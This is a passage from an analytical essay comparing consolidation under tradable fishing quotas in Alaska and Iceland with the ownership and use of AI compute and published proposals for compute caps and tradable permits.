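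Quota owners charge high rents. According to the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *17-Year Program Review for the Crab Rationalization Management Program* (2024), they typically get 65% of the value of red king crab caught on leased quota and 50% for snow crab, after some costs are deducted. If a boat lands red king crab worth $1 million after those deductions, all of it on leased quota, the quota owners receive $650,000, and the boat, captain and crew share the other $350,000.

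These percentages are voluntary ceilings that the fishers' cooperatives ask their members to respect, so the market rate might be higher. Rents are high because skippers with room on their boats bid them up, as in the ten-boat example. The council's analysts thought that rents would fall on their own only if the catch limits rose enough to fill the fleet, which has not happened since the quotas began.

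Crew wages have fallen as a percentage of the catch's value, though daily pay can still be good. In the red king crab fishery, crew averaged $1,626 a day in 2018 and $1,368 in 2020, and captains earned roughly two and a half times as much. In the snow crab fishery, the average was above $1,000 a day in 2019 and 2021 but below $900 in 2020 and 2022.

The council reserved 3% of the first crab quota for captains and crew, divided according to their past work, while boat owners received the other 97% (Federal Register, 2008). Holders of these crew shares have to keep working in the fishery, which seems to have kept the shares changing hands. By 2021 for snow crab and 2023 for red king crab, the newcomers who held crew shares outnumbered the people who had received them at the start.

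After the pandemic and a collapse in the snow crab stock, the government closed some fisheries and set very low limits in others, and many crew members could not find enough work to meet the requirement. In the 2023–24 season the government revoked some crew shares for the first time. It later changed the rules so that it could return the shares and give holders more leeway. Fishing has since picked up, and Reuther (2026), in *Bering Sea crabbers buoyed by increased catch limits this season*, reported higher limits for the seasons that opened on 15 October.

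In 2025 the council considered changing who may buy crew shares and how much each person may use in some of the crab fisheries. It hoped that more flexibility would bring in new people. Allowing more people to buy could do that, but a higher cap would let each holder take a larger part of a pool that is only 3% of the total, which could reduce the number of holders. The council scheduled the decision for its December meeting (North Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025)).

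Crew members who want to own more than that have had limited help. A federal programme approved 18 loans for crab quota, worth $5.7 million in total, between the 2011 and 2023 fiscal years. The largest cooperative used to offer crew at least 10% of the quota its members sold, but when the fishery declined it stopped paying for the website that advertised the sales.

The crab programme also gave quota to processors, which the halibut system had not done. Each year 90% of the crab allotted to the owners of catcher boats must be delivered in a particular region, to a processor that holds matching processing shares. Boat owners and processors have five days to agree on deliveries. After that, a boat owner can claim any processor's uncommitted shares by notifying the processor.

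A boat owner who dislikes the price therefore has few other buyers, so the council added an arbitration system. If the two sides can't agree, each submits a proposal, and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it. If the boat owner asks for $8 a pound and the processor offers $6, the arbitrator can't settle on $7, so both sides have a reason to make moderate proposals. Only the boat owners can start a case about price. They won both cases they had brought since the previous review, in the 2021–22 season.

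Arbitration can set the price of crab, but it can't ensure that a processor stays solvent and pays. In 2023–24 some boat owners delivered crab to a processor with matching shares and had still not been paid when the review came out the following August. Only eight processors were active in 2022, the fewest since at least 2003. The council had loosened the cap on how much crab one plant may process by no longer counting crab the plant handles for other shareholders. On the island of St. Paul, which the regional delivery rule was meant to protect, the crab plant has been idle since the 2021–22 season.

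Much of what is known about crew pay in the crab fisheries comes from annual economic reports, which the North Pacific Fishery Management Council describes as a mandatory census of the owners and leaseholders of boats and processing plants. In October 2025 the council recommended abolishing the reports because its members thought the data had been of limited use relative to the cost of collecting it (North Pacific Fishery Management Council). The halibut and sablefish fisheries never had such reports, so the twenty-year review could only estimate what had happened to their crews.

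## Was consolidation the purpose or the harm, and can it be undone?

Alaska's council wanted fewer boats but many owners, and these aims conflict because an owner who leaves the fishery usually sells to someone who stays. Iceland and New Zealand faced the same conflict. All three governments adopted tradable quotas partly to get rid of surplus boats, so some consolidation was intended. The dispute is over how far it should go and how it affects people who own no quota.

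### What fewer boats saved

Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew report in *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs* (2015) that before 1995 some halibut openings off Alaska lasted only 24 hours, and the sablefish season had shrunk to 20 days. A skipper with one day to fish goes out whatever the weather, so the longer season under quotas probably made the work safer. The smaller fleet also costs less to run, and inspectors have fewer boats to watch.

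Some of these gains would exist without any trade. A guaranteed share of the catch removes the reason to race for fish even if nobody may sell it, and trade mainly adds a way to retire boats. Oostdijk found that quotas reduce overfishing, but found less support for making them transferable and none for making them last longer.

Iceland was slow to retire fishing capacity. Many vessels left in the 1990s, but according to Byrne the fleet's tonnage began to fall only around 2008, and its total engine power was still higher in 2019 than in 1990. Owners could have left at a profit much earlier. In 1991–92 the country's quota was worth 13% more than the book value of all its fishing capital, and by 1997–98 it was worth more than twice as much. Byrne suggests that owners may have waited because they expected quota prices to keep rising. Quota was therefore becoming concentrated in fewer companies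 for well over a decade before the fleet's capacity fell.

A company also doesn't need a large part of the national quota to fill a boat. The largest holders of cod, haddock and saithe quota spread it over several vessels, and Byrne found that the ownership ceilings hindered efficient fishing by individual vessels only for Greenland halibut. Processing is a better argument for size, since a modern factory needs more fish than one boat can bring, but a factory can also buy from boats it doesn't own.

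### What it cost everyone else

Iceland exports most of its fish to markets where its companies have many competitors. The main arguments in Iceland against concentrated quota have therefore been about power over local people and would-be entrants. Byrne thinks a review of the ceilings should weigh that power rather than the effect on customers, which is the usual concern.

*Redistribution in Environmental Permit Markets* (Aspelund 2025) provides the best evidence on crews. Iceland's small boats could not trade quota before 2001, while large boats already could, so Aspelund compared how the two groups changed after the small boats joined. Boats with above-median catches per person per day gained 15 percentage points of the catch from less productive ones, which is the efficiency gain economists expect from trade. But the productive boats needed fewer people, and demand for labour fell by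 12%. Among workers who stayed in fishing, trade also widened the earnings gap between low- and high-income workers by 25%. Workers did not make up their losses with income from other jobs.

Crew members who kept their jobs could do well, however. Byrne and colleagues had earlier found that fishermen earned a good deal more than workers in fish processing, even after adjusting for the risk of accidents. This extra pay, together with money that passed to processors and the state, exceeded the fishing companies' reported economic profits every year from 2008 to 2014. A strong union can evidently protect the pay of the remaining crew, but it can't do much for deckhands whose boats have left the fishery.

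Political influence is harder to measure. Byrne cites reports that Icelandic fishing interests have financed parties, politicians and media outlets, but adds that evidence of such efforts to protect profits is hard to find. Research on the losses is thinner than research on the savings. *Distributional Outcomes and Governance in Marine Fisheries* (Grainger, Nøstbakken and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the economics of fishing and found that work on distribution was underdeveloped, while efficiency and the recovery of fish stocks had received wide attention.

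### The price of Alaska's limits

Alaska's rules against consolidation made quota less profitable to own, and Kroetz and colleagues estimated the loss from quota sale prices. A buyer pays for the profits expected from a share in all later years, so a rule that makes the share more expensive to fish lowers the buyer's offer.

Alaska is a good place to test this because the same fishery has both restricted and nearly unrestricted quota. A company may own class A quota, rent it out and use it on a boat of any length. The boat-length limits and the owner-operator rule apply to the other classes, and some quota in every class comes in blocks.

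Kroetz and colleagues had confidential records of 4,870 halibut and 2,160 sablefish sales, and their main estimates cover 2000 to 2011. They removed sales between relatives or business partners because those prices might not reflect the market. They then used a regression to compare the prices of restricted and unrestricted quota, holding fishing area, year and season constant. The table shows the halibut results in 2012 dollars per pound of annual entitlement.

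| Halibut quota | Discount against class A, both unblocked | Further discount if blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Class B (boats over 60 feet) | $2.63 | $1.55 |
| Class C (35 to 60 feet) | $3.04 | $2.19 |
| Class D (up to 35 feet) | $5.24 | $2.54 |

In these years boats of the same length and type landed both class A and class B halibut, so the $2.63 discount on class B must mostly reflect the freedom that class A gives owners to hold quota through a company, rent it out and stay ashore. This discount is half of the discount on the smallest boats' quota.

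To get the total loss, Kroetz and colleagues multiplied each discount by the number of pounds in that category and added up the results:

loss = sum of (unrestricted price − restricted price) × restricted pounds

The block and vessel-class rules together reduced the value of halibut quota by $117 million and sablefish quota by $39 million, or 25% and 9% of what the quota would have been worth in 2011 without the rules. (The same paper's introduction gives slightly higher losses of $121 million and $46 million.) For halibut, the class rule alone cost about $73 million and the blocks alone about $28 million. The combined loss is larger than the sum of the two because each rule makes the other more burdensome.

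The totals are present values covering all the years the rules last. At a 5% interest rate, $117 million equals a loss of about $5.9 million a year, in a fishery that took in $205 million in 2011. The loss was therefore small compared with sales, though large compared with profits. If the rules kept 100 extra boats fishing, the loss would be about $59,000 a year per boat. Kroetz and colleagues didn't estimate how many boats and jobs the rules preserved, or how much crew income, so their figures can't show whether Alaska got good value.

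The estimate also leaves out the holding caps, because Kroetz and colleagues had evidence that fishers got around them. It relies on few sales, since class A made up only 1% of the halibut transactions with a recorded price. If much more quota became unrestricted, its price might fall, and the estimated loss would have been too high. A quota price reflects only what the owner earns, so a rule that left more of the catch's value to the crew would lower the price even if nothing was wasted.

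### What Iceland got for its limits

Aspelund estimated the benefits of two Icelandic rules. One keeps small-boat quota in a separate market, where it sells for about 30% less. The other requires owners to catch at least half of their annual entitlement rather than rent it out, and in 16% of the yearly records the owner is just above that minimum. Aspelund modeled how boats trade and fish, then removed each rule from the model to see what would change.

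The separate market cost 5% of the gains from trade and the half-catch rule cost 15%. For each dollar of lost profit, the separate market created 20 times as much work as the half-catch rule, because small boats need more labour for the same catch. Each job it created cost about $76,000, which is within the usual range for public investment programmes in rich countries. The half-catch rule was better at helping the lowest-paid workers, but moving one dollar from the better-paid half of fishery workers to the other half this way cost $6.19, nearly four times what it costs through the American tax system.

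These results weaken the claim that any limit on trade is wasteful. They also show how much the outcome depends on choosing a limit that fits its aim. But neither Aspelund nor Kroetz and colleagues estimated the cost of an ownership cap, the rule that Iceland and New Zealand argue about most, so that cost is still unknown.

### The transitional gains trap

Even if a government decides that ownership has become too concentrated, taking quota back may hurt people who paid for it. Tullock (1975) described this problem for government favours in general and named it the transitional gains trap. The first beneficiaries of a scheme gain when it begins. The price of the right soon includes all the future profit, so later buyers earn only an ordinary return, and ending the scheme causes them large losses. Tullock wrote that these later buyers "usually will be injured by cancellation of the original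 gift" (quoted in Moorhouse 1984, *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?*).

Suppose an initial recipient gets quota for 100 tonnes, which earns $200,000 a year above all other costs. A newcomer borrows $2 million at 10% interest and buys it. The interest is $200,000 a year, so the newcomer makes a normal living from the boat and nothing extra from the quota. If the government then cancels the quota, the recipient keeps the $2 million and the newcomer still owes it to the bank. A new fee of $50,000 a year would have a similar but smaller effect, because it would cut the quota's value to $1.5 million.

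How far Iceland is in this trap depends on how much current owners have paid, after accounting for any gains from quota they got free. By 2000 most of the country's bottom-fish quota had passed to new owners, which suggests that Iceland is almost fully in the trap. But a company that bought quota may also have had some free, and may have made enough from the free quota to cover the purchase.

Byrne, Oostdijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Transitional Gains Trap in Grandfathered Individual Transferable Quota Fisheries*, proposed a measure that accounts for windfall profits from grandfathered quota, which is allocated free to those already fishing. They add up what owners have invested in quota, subtract their windfall profits, and divide by the value of all quota. For example, in a fishery whose quota is worth 200, one company received 100 free, made a windfall of 30 and spent 50 on more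 quota, so its net investment is 20. A newcomer spent 50 and had no windfall. Both bought their quota from two owners who have left the fishery. Half of the quota has changed hands, but the measure is only (20 + 50) / 200, or 35%.

For Iceland, Byrne's 2021 thesis put the measure generally below 60% by 2016, with large differences between species. The published paper gives 29% for the whole system, and Byrne and colleagues conclude that the trap is not a major constraint there. According to both versions, the result is sensitive to assumptions. The thesis used average quota prices and a 6% cost of capital. A modest change in that rate can change the result considerably, because over 25 years a sum grows to 2.7 times its size at 4%, 4.3 times at 6% and 6.8 times at 8%.

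The thesis also excluded mergers because it treated them as owners pooling their interests. That seems generous where one company simply bought another, and it would make the trap look smaller. A low average can also hide a few companies that paid full price for nearly all their quota, and those companies have the strongest reason to fight a reversal.

Governments can reduce owners' losses by announcing well in advance that their rights will end. Kay (2004), in *nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, doubted that this would work for New York taxi licences, because nobody would want to buy an asset certain to lose value. But Norwegian fishers buy quota that, once moved from one boat to another, lapses after 20 or 25 years, depending on the boat's length group. At a 10% interest rate, a right that lasts 20 more years is worth about 85% as much as a permanent one, so an owner who had paid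 $2 million would lose roughly $300,000 with 20 years' notice, rather than everything. At 5%, the loss would be 38%, which is harder to accept but still far from confiscation.

Limits on ownership are harder to tighten than to loosen for a similar reason. Lowering a ceiling forces companies that obeyed the old one to sell, while raising it doesn't force anyone to. Byrne calls this a ratchet and notes that Iceland had raised its ceilings once, in 2002, although companies apparently didn't need larger holdings to fill their boats. Fishing fees, by contrast, had gone up and down with changes of government.

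### The United Nations finding of 2007

People left out of the first allocation also have a complaint, regardless of what later buyers paid for quota. In October 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which hears cases under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, upheld a complaint by two Icelandic fishermen, Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson. The authorities had refused them quota, and the courts had convicted them of fishing without it.

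The committee accepted that a temporary preference for established boats might have been reasonable when the stocks were in danger. It objected that the law behind the 1991 system had made the preference permanent. Owners who no longer used their quota could sell it or rent it out instead of returning it to the state for a fairer allocation. A majority of the committee found that this broke the covenant's ban on discrimination. It asked Iceland to compensate the two men and to review its fisheries system.

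Such findings do not bind governments, and Iceland paid no compensation. In 2009 it opened a summer fishery in which small coastal boats can fish without quota. In a non-binding referendum in 2012, more than 80% of voters wanted a new constitution to declare that natural resources not privately owned belong to the nation, but parliament never adopted it, and the owners of permanent shares kept them.

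### The fishing fee of 2025

A fee lets the public recover some of the profit without changing who owns the quotas. Iceland introduced one by law in 2002 and later based it on profit, which gave companies a reason to report lower profits. Many companies own both boats and factories, so they sell fish to themselves at a price they set under agreed guidelines. A low price moves profit from the boats, which owe the fee, to the factory, which doesn't. Byrne found that the state's share between 2001 and 2014 was far below the official rate, and suggested that this pricing may explain the gap.

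In 2025 the industry minister, Hanna Katrín Friðriksson, proposed basing the fee on market prices. The bill used Icelandic auction prices for cod and haddock and Norwegian prices for herring, blue whiting and mackerel, and it kept the rate at 33% of profit. The government expected up to 10 billion krónur a year (about $73 million) on top of the existing 10.2 billion. The total would be about 12% of the value of the 2024 catch, which The Reykjavík Grapevine (2025) put at 171 billion krónur.

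Parliament debated the bill for 160 hours, longer than any other in its history, until the speaker ended the debate despite the opposition's protests. It passed on 14 July by 34 votes to 23, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country*. To ease the change for fishing towns, members agreed that companies would pay 85% of the new fee in 2026 and 95% in 2027. They also ordered a report, due by the end of 2027, on the effects on those towns.

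The industry association, Fisheries Iceland, said that the state would now take more than 70% of fishing profits once other charges were included. It predicted less investment and more exports of unprocessed fish, as Fish Farmer's *Industry anger as Iceland fishing fees bill goes through* reported. The government said that companies would keep 67%. The figures may differ partly because the two sides measure profit differently. Suppose a boat catches fish at a cost of 80 and its owner's factory books them at 100, although they would fetch 120 at auction. The old fee was a third of the boat's recorded profit of 20, or about 6.6. The new fee is a third of the 40 profit at auction prices, or about 13.2. It leaves the company 67% of the profit at auction prices but equals 66% of the profit in the boat's accounts.

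The law's early effect has confused this argument. Guðmundur Kristjánsson, the chief executive of Brim, said in October 2026 that fishing fees had fallen from the year before (Gunnarsson, 2026, *Veiðigjöldin lækkað en ekki hækkað á þessu ári*). He blamed a complicated formula that can raise or lower fees, and said that nobody dared to invest in fishing any more. An opposition leader had predicted in 2025 that the minister would soon be in court over the law, but companies were still paying the fee in October 2026.

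Byrne's thesis suggests collecting the fee in quota, which avoids arguments about prices because nobody has to value the fish. If quota yields 6% of its value a year and the state wants a third of that, each owner hands over 2% of their quota annually. After 34 years, the state would have collected half of today's quota, and auctioning it would show what it was worth. Byrne doesn't expect Iceland to do this. Even if it did, the largest companies could buy the quota back unless the auction excluded them, in which case the public would get the money but ownership would stay as concentrated as before.

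## Who holds AI compute now, and what tradable rights to it have been proposed?

No government or international body runs a tradable cap on AI compute. Companies buy as many chips as they can afford and obtain, subject to export controls, and those without chips rent them. An authority allocating compute quotas would therefore start from what companies have already bought. Outsiders must estimate those holdings because companies rarely publish them.

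### Who owns the chips

The fullest estimates of who owns AI compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It converts every AI chip into the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used processor, with the same peak speed. By that measure, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of them, mostly chips of its own design. Epoch AI calculated from the same data that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

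Chinese companies together own just over 5% of AI compute, and that share has been falling. The figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

The holdings give a rough HHI for ownership:

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 625 |
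| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.55 million | 2.75% | 8 |
| All Chinese companies | 1 million | 5% | 0 to 25 |
| Everyone else | 4.2 million | 21% | 0 to about 100 |

The total is between 1,250 and 1,370, about the same as for seven or eight equal owners. The lower figure comes from counting the Chinese companies and "everyone else" as many tiny owners. The upper one comes from counting China as a single owner and assuming that nobody in the last row is bigger than Oracle. Either way, ownership is moderately concentrated under the current American merger bands and unconcentrated under the 2010 bands, much like New Zealand's trevally quota.

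The shares are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates Google's holdings of chips it designed at almost 4 million H100-equivalents but thinks the true number could be anywhere from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Across that range, with everyone else's holdings unchanged, the five largest owners' part of the score varies from about 1,130 to 1,300. For Nvidia chips, which make up most of the total, Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. The data also stop at the end of 2025, a year in which the world's stock of AI compute tripled.

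An HHI calculated by company may be the wrong measure if states are to hold the quota. The five large American companies and SpaceXAI together own about 74% of the chips, and some of the owners grouped as "everyone else" are American too. Counting the United States as one holder gives an HHI of at least 5,500, about four times the figure by company. But Epoch AI counts chips by the owner's home country and doesn't track where they are. A treaty that allotted compute by location would start from different shares, because American companies also build data centres abroad.

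### Who uses them

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI lab at the end of 2025, yet it hardly appears in the ownership figures. When a lab rents computing power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes the chips to the cloud company that rents them out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates what five labs used for research, training and running their models in December 2025:

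| Lab | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Share of chips in operation | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | Meta |
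| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | SpaceXAI |

The shares assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running, which allows three months between the sale of a chip and its first use. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and every share rises by a third. The five labs add about 325 points to an HHI of users, but the full score is unknown because nobody has listed who uses the rest of the compute. Some of the rest goes to smaller AI developers, and Google and Meta use a lot to choose which posts and ads people see.

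The labs' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year while the total triples. They would use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. That can't go on for long, since the labs would soon be limited by how fast the whole industry can build. But it would make compute use much more concentrated, even if the labs owned no chips.

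Anthropic has grown mainly by renting. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). In the spring it agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another. The deal gave Anthropic the use of some 300,000 H100-equivalents without changing the ownership figures.

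In its stock market listing filings, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of compute commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. If an authority issued compute quota to chip owners, Google and Amazon would receive the quota for machines that Anthropic has already agreed to pay for. If it issued quota to users, the cloud companies could own chips that only those users were allowed to run.

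### What the cloud companies own of the labs

The largest owners of chips also own parts of the labs that rent them. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest shareholdings from the company's final prospectus.

| Cloud company | Lab | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, without votes |
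| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, without votes |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | about 27% before the 2026 funding round, about 23.5% after it |
| Amazon | OpenAI | about 6% if it invests everything it has promised |

Amazon's stake in Anthropic could reach 23.6% if all its convertible notes became shares. A 12% limit restricts the conversion for now, and Amazon chose not to waive it for the listing. Microsoft also holds a stake in Anthropic. It bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing and had already reported a $3.2 billion gain on an earlier investment (Microsoft (2026)).

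Published figures for Microsoft's share of OpenAI disagree. It received 27% when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, and Microsoft's accounts for March 2026 still gave approximately that number. Malik (2026) put it at about 23.5% in February. New investment probably explains the gap. In OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), the company announced $110 billion of new money, including $50 billion from Amazon, at a value of $730 billion before the money arrived. Once all of it is paid in, Microsoft's 27% shrinks to

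27% × 730 / (730 + 110) = 23.5%

and Amazon's $50 billion buys 50 / 840, or about 6%. Amazon paid only $15 billion at the start, so its present stake is smaller. Later investors would shrink both figures further.

None of these stakes is a majority, so a test like Iceland's would probably ignore them all. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through one special share. But the cloud companies have influence that doesn't depend on votes. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought its AI model, Claude, through the cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic warned investors that these companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that they might put their own need for compute, or that of Anthropic's rivals, ahead of Anthropic's.

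### Four ways to limit compute

Published plans for a market in compute are few and short. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for inference (running trained models for customers). Christoph's 2026 World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for training. Under both proposals, companies would hold the rights. Proposed agreements between states have more often set a ceiling without trade, as in Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. The closest a government has come to issuing shares of compute is an American export rule of January 2025, which set allotments for countries.

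| Plan | What it limits | Unit | Allocation | Trade | Limit on one holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornstein and Bedi | Inference by large AI companies | Electrical power | Free, by computing done and an efficiency standard | Yes, with saving for later years | None on holdings |
| Christoph | High-stakes training runs | Compute, weighted by risk | Auction | Yes | None |
| Miotti and Wasil | The compute behind any one AI system | Compute | None, since everyone faces the same ceiling | No | The ceiling itself |
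| US export rule, 2025 | Advanced chips sent abroad | Processing performance | Allotments by country | No | On where a company's chips are, not how many it has |

### Allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi worry that AI wastes electricity and that only a few companies can afford to compete. They leave training out because they fear that capping it would harm research. That leaves a lot uncovered, since OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research. Each year a governing body would give every company above a certain level of computing

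allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1. Suppose the benchmark is one megawatt per unit of output, and two companies each produce 100 units. Each gets 100 one-megawatt allowances. The first needs only 80 because its chips and software are efficient, so it can sell 20. The second needs 125, so it has to buy allowances, but only 20 are for sale. It must also cut its power use by five megawatts, improve its efficiency or pay a heavy penalty.

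This is a looser cap than a total allowable catch. The governing body sets how much power to allow for each operation but not the total, which depends on how much computing the companies do. If they all doubled their output while the benchmark fell by 10%, the governing body would issue 80% more allowances. Bornstein and Bedi mention averaging output over two years, as the European carbon market does, which would slow that growth without stopping it. They also expect a falling benchmark to reduce the total number of operations, but companies could run as many as before if the benchmark fell only as fast as their efficiency improved.

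Their proof that trading reduces computing rests on a simple model. A company gains from using more operations, x, but each extra one helps less, and each costs an amount a to run. A number k describes how fast the benefit fades. Without allowances the company's best choice is

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

If allowances sell for b per operation, every operation the company runs also costs it the b it could have earned by selling the allowance:

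x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1, a running cost of 1 and an allowance price of 3, the company's compute use falls from 1 to 0.5. The free allotment does not appear in the formula, so it affects the company's wealth but not how much it computes. This is the independence property again, since no company in the model can move the allowance price. But the same paper calls the market for advanced AI an oligopoly, and Hahn's model predicts that the initial allotment does matter in a market with a few very large traders.

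Only companies above the computing threshold receive allowances, in proportion to the computing they already run, much as fishing boats received quota for past catch. Bornstein and Bedi expect start-ups and academics to earn money by selling spare allowances, but a university laboratory below the threshold would be exempt from the rule and have none to sell. The plan also doesn't limit how many allowances a company can hold. The governing body may lower a company's assistance factor for "monopolistic actions", which would shrink its free allotment, but the company could then buy the difference.

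### Permits for training

Christoph's regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, mainly by how much compute they use, and cap the total compute for such runs in each period. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards, and their judgment would set a multiplier on the number of permits a run needs. At a multiplier of 0.8, a run of 100 units of compute would take 80 permits, and at 1.5 it would take 150. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

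Because of the multiplier, a fixed number of permits doesn't mean a fixed amount of compute. A thousand permits would cover 1,250 units of training by developers rated at 0.8 but only 667 by developers rated at 1.5. Christoph intends this, so that companies can save money by becoming safer. But the ceiling on compute would rise as companies became safer or just learned how to get better ratings.

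Christoph sets no holding limit, despite worrying that advanced AI is concentrating in a handful of firms and that reform will get harder the longer this continues. The proposal relies on the market to send scarce compute to its most valuable uses. Tradable fishing quota went to the highest bidders on the same principle. Evaluations could also favour large laboratories, which can spread the cost of safety staff and testing over many runs and so pay less per run than a newcomer with one.

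Auctions would at least avoid giving the first permits away. Christoph wants to spend the proceeds on audits and infrastructure in countries that have little of either, and suggests that groups of countries recognise each other's audits. Poorer states would then get money and expertise, but no permits to use, withhold or sell.

### A ceiling with nothing to trade

Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would ban the development of any AI system that needs more than an agreed amount of compute, and would commit governments to negotiate an international agency to enforce the ban. They want to prevent a catastrophe from very powerful systems, so it doesn't matter to them who would pay most for the right to build one.

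Such a treaty creates no quota, so nobody could accumulate it or lose an investment in it if governments later lowered the ceiling, though a company's chips might lose value. But the ceiling applies to each system separately, whereas a total allowable catch limits everyone's fishing combined. A company with a million chips could train many systems just below the ceiling while a small company trained one, and both would comply. The treaty therefore does nothing about concentrated ownership of compute.

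### The export rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in the last days of the Biden administration. Under the framework, the United States and 18 allies faced no limit on advanced chips, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could get essentially none. Every other country received an allotment for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 H100s, which its government could double by making an agreement with Washington on security and technology. One buyer's orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year didn't count towards the allotment.

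Each licence a buyer obtained used up part of a country's allotment, and a country that used little of its share could not sell the rest to another country. In that respect the allotments were more like a catch limit for each harbour than tradable quota.

Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies that met security requirements could instead apply for a general approval to build abroad without using up the host country's allotment. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Trusted companies based in the middle group of countries could apply for a separate limit, equal to about 320,000 H100s over two years.

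Limits set as a percentage of a company's own chips allow the biggest companies to place the most chips. With its holdings at the end of 2025, Google could have put 350,000 H100-equivalents in a single country with an allotment of 50,000, while a cloud company with 100,000 could have put 7,000 there. The rule limited where large companies could put their chips, but not how many they could own. It aimed to keep the most advanced computing in friendly hands, and a few large American companies are easier to supervise than hundreds of foreign ones.

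The country allotments were never tried. The rule's main requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Nvidia had also opposed the rule.

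## Where does the comparison with fisheries hold for compute, and where does it fail?

None of these plans has taken effect, so no compute quota has been traded. Any claim about whether it would consolidate is an inference from fisheries, models of permit markets, and how companies buy and rent chips now.

### What would carry over

Today a new AI company can get chips without an existing company giving any up, because manufacturers keep making more. Under a fixed cap on compute, it would have to buy quota from a current holder, just as a newcomer to Icelandic fishing had to buy out an existing operator. That makes consolidation more likely, since the companies best placed to buy are usually those that already hold quota.

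A growing cap would weaken this effect. The 2026 scenario *AI 2040* proposes a "Plan A" under which countries would limit how much compute and how many robots they build. Companies would bid for permits and could trade them freely, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, puts the allowed growth at fourfold a year and the American cap for 2032 at 5 billion H100-equivalents, 250 times what the world had bought by the end of 2025. At that rate, three-quarters of the compute existing at the end of each year would be new. The yearly sale of permits would matter far more than trade in old ones, and the companies with the most money could outbid the others every time.

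Free initial shares also favour large holders. Large companies can be efficient and have spare allowances to sell, as can the small, efficient companies that Bornstein and Bedi expect to profit. They mention that Google cut the emissions from each prompt more than thirtyfold. If a large company gets 1,000 allowances, a small one gets 100 and each needs only 80% of its share, the large one has 200 to sell and the small one has 20. An auction would remove this windfall, but richer companies would still have an advantage. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that under Plan A the public would share the proceeds of the permits while a narrow group still owned the compute.

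Large buyers can raise money more easily, which already helps them get a growing share of compute. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. Manufacturers can respond to high prices by making more chips, but nobody can make more quota, so under a fixed cap the same buying would probably raise prices further and push out more small users. Since the two labs are gaining share without any quota system, a later rise in concentration wouldn't prove that quota trading had caused it. The same problem arises in Norway, where the fishing fleet was shrinking long before its owners could trade quota.

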